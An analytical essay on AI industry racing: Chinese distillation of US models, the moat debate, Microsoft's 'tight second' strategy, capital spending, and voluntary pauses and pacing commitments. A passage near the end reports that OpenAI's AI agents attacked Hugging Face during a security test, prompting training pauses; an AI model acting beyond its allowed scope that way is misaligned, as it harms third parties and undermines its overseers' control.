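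How much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress is still disputed. In NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, a Reuters investigation from shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026, a US official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic now attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, but as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, such figures don't show how much distillation contributed.

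A company that mainly distils other companies' models can't get far ahead of those models, whereas one that mainly does its own research could overtake the leader. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have warned that relying too much on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

American companies are trying to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the US government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist.

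### The argument over moats

People in the industry have been arguing about moats since May 2023, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a Google employee's leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated the memo inside Google in early April. A few weeks earlier, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked, and volunteers around the world had begun to improve it.

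Sernau claimed that these volunteers were doing things with $100 that Google struggled to do with $10 million. University researchers had built the model Vicuna for about $300, partly by training it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, an early case of distillation. He thought keeping secrets was pointless while researchers moved freely between companies, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one was as good. He recommended that Google publish the weights of its small models.

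Google has since released its Gemma models with open weights, as Sernau's memo recommended, while keeping its best models closed. Sernau was right that methods would spread quickly. But open-weight developers took longer to match GPT-4 than he seems to have expected, and customers did pay for closed models. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it, as did other researchers they asked.

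The argument intensified again in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, then lost about 17 percent of its market value. Investors may have sold because they thought followers could now match the leaders cheaply and the leaders would therefore buy fewer chips.

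In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that cheaper training makes companies spend more. He also thought DeepSeek had saved less than it seemed. DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, he said, and Anthropic had trained one of those for a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek also reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.

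In Amodei's hypothetical example, spending $1 million on training might produce a model that solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, $10 million might produce one that solves 40 percent, and $100 million one that solves 60 percent. If somebody finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the 40 percent model would cost only $5 million. He says companies use the whole saving to train a better model, because a better model is worth so much.

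Whether companies would spend more depends on how fast a model's value rises with its ability. If each extra percentage point is worth the same amount, the most profitable budget doesn't change, and the company gets about 6 more points for the same money. If each extra 20 points roughly triples the model's value, the most profitable budget doubles. Amodei's claim therefore holds only if value rises steeply with ability. He thinks it does, and says another tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

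This addresses only part of the worry about followers. A company can use a cheaper training method itself, even if a rival discovered it. But when a rival matches its finished model, the company loses some of the value that made training worthwhile. DeepSeek published both efficient methods and a model that rivalled OpenAI's. Amodei explains why the efficient methods might increase spending, but he doesn't show that the competition had no effect.

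#### Microsoft's very tight second

Microsoft said it had chosen to follow. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told CNBC that waiting three to six months for others to go first made it cheaper to build models for particular uses. He said the strategy was "to really play a very tight second", NBC San Diego reported. This is the waiting game from the patent models.

Microsoft had less choice than Suleyman's remark suggested. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (November 2025). The partnership also gave it access to OpenAI's best models, so it had little need to copy anybody. Once a new agreement lifted the restrictions, Suleyman set up a team to work at "the absolute frontier".

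By June 2026 Microsoft, the industry's best-known voluntary follower, was trying to catch up with the leaders. Suleyman told Semafor that its models were level with the best of a few months earlier, which was about where he had wanted them to be in 2025, but he now intended to close the remaining gap. He refused to let his team distil other companies' models, so Microsoft was paying more than a follower has to. Investors were worried too, and its shares had fallen 16 percent since the start of the year. Microsoft gave up following soon after it was free to lead, though one company's example can't prove much.

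### What the companies have spent

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2025. As of their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 percent more. Tom's Hardware reported these totals from figures the Financial Times compiled. In July, according to SiliconANGLE, Alphabet raised its plan again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

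Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Capital spending is only partly a sign of racing, because companies also need data centres to serve customers and would build many of them even if nobody cared who came first. Microsoft was among the four big spenders even when it was content to be second. Spending compute on experiments is a better sign, because experiments are meant to produce the next model. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for them.

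### Why spending rose anyway

Companies may keep spending despite such short leads because compute is the real moat. Epoch AI concludes that compute matters more than anything else in deciding who can compete at the frontier. It expects the gap between America and China to persist for at least two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. If compute is the moat, a Chinese company could copy a method and still lack the hardware to use it at the same scale. But compute explains less about the race between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, since all three have plenty.

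Customer lock-in may also be a moat, though the evidence is mixed. Microsoft had an early lead with its Copilot assistants, then lost it to ChatGPT, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Suleyman says that use of the top companies' models closely tracks the models' performance on tests. If he is right, customers leave a product that falls behind, so lock-in is weak and even a short lead can be valuable.

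A lead of a few months could pay well enough if models go out of date quickly. In the 60-month example, a leader earns 10 a month until the follower arrives and 2 a month afterwards. Suppose the companies replace the product every 12 months, and the leader is four months ahead with each version. The leader then earns 56 from each version and the follower earns 16. After five versions, the leader would be 200 ahead, nearly as much as the 240 from a two-year lead with one product. But it would also have to pay for five rounds of research, and Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

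Investors may also be paying for a lead they expect to become durable. Amodei wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead might become a lasting advantage because AI can eventually help to build better AI, and Sytsma's simulations show how this could happen. That expectation would solve Jordan's puzzle about why investors fund models that governments could steal. But nobody can test this explanation until such a lead appears or fails to appear.

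Close rivals may push the leaders to work harder. Most stage-race models predict that firms work hardest when they are level, as the three American companies nearly are. In the example of step-by-step innovation, the technology advanced fastest at a copying rate that matches the four-month lag of open-weight models. The match is a coincidence, because the profits in the example were invented, but the example shows that copying this fast need not slow progress.

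Spending rose while followers stayed close, as all these explanations predict, so we can't tell from the rise which is right. Fast followers may also have reduced the incentive to race despite the rise. Perhaps the four big companies would have planned $900 billion for 2026 if nobody could copy a model in less than five years. To find out, we would need a second AI industry with the same technology and customers but slow followers.

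The release of R1 is the nearest thing to an experiment. Investors apparently learned from it that followers were faster than they had thought, and spending still kept rising, which counts against a strong version of the moat argument. But the effect of that news is hard to isolate, because R1 was also evidence that training could be cheaper, reasoning models were just then giving companies a promising new way to spend money, and demand was growing quickly. If Anthropic's new safeguards lengthen followers' lag, they may provide a test in the other direction, though their effect would be just as hard to isolate.

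Racing may also be partly why the lags between leaders and followers are short. Leaders that race release models sooner and sell access more widely, which gives followers more to distil.

### Pausing with rivals close behind

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the promise. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

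When the new policy took effect on 24 February, Anthropic's best released model was 1.4 points behind Google's on Epoch AI's index, so on public evidence Anthropic had no lead. With three companies this close, none is likely to have a significant lead for long. Companies can also have better models they haven't released, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's condition is met.

The policy fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader could wait for a close rival because it expected the rival to slow down too, but Anthropic had no assurance that Google or OpenAI would do so.

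Later that year OpenAI did pause some of its work without a long lead over its competitors. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. After another incident in September, it paused more work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

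The short lead may have meant that OpenAI would lose less by pausing, as in the 60-month example. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and it might have paused even if being first had been very valuable.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

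The evaluators, much like those Fudenberg and Koh suggested, reduce a company's lead only slightly, which may be why Anthropic could accept them unilaterally. Slowing down unilaterally would reduce its lead more, and neither company promised to do that.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

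Any American agreement would also have to allow for the followers in China, so the dispute over distillation matters. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that depends on spillovers takes longer to catch up than one that does its own research. So if the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of China's strategy, American companies could pause for longer than the short lag suggests.

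Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead further. So would the tighter limits on chip exports that Washington announced shortly before the November summit, where Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet. Both measures would give American companies more time to pause, and would also make staying ahead more valuable.
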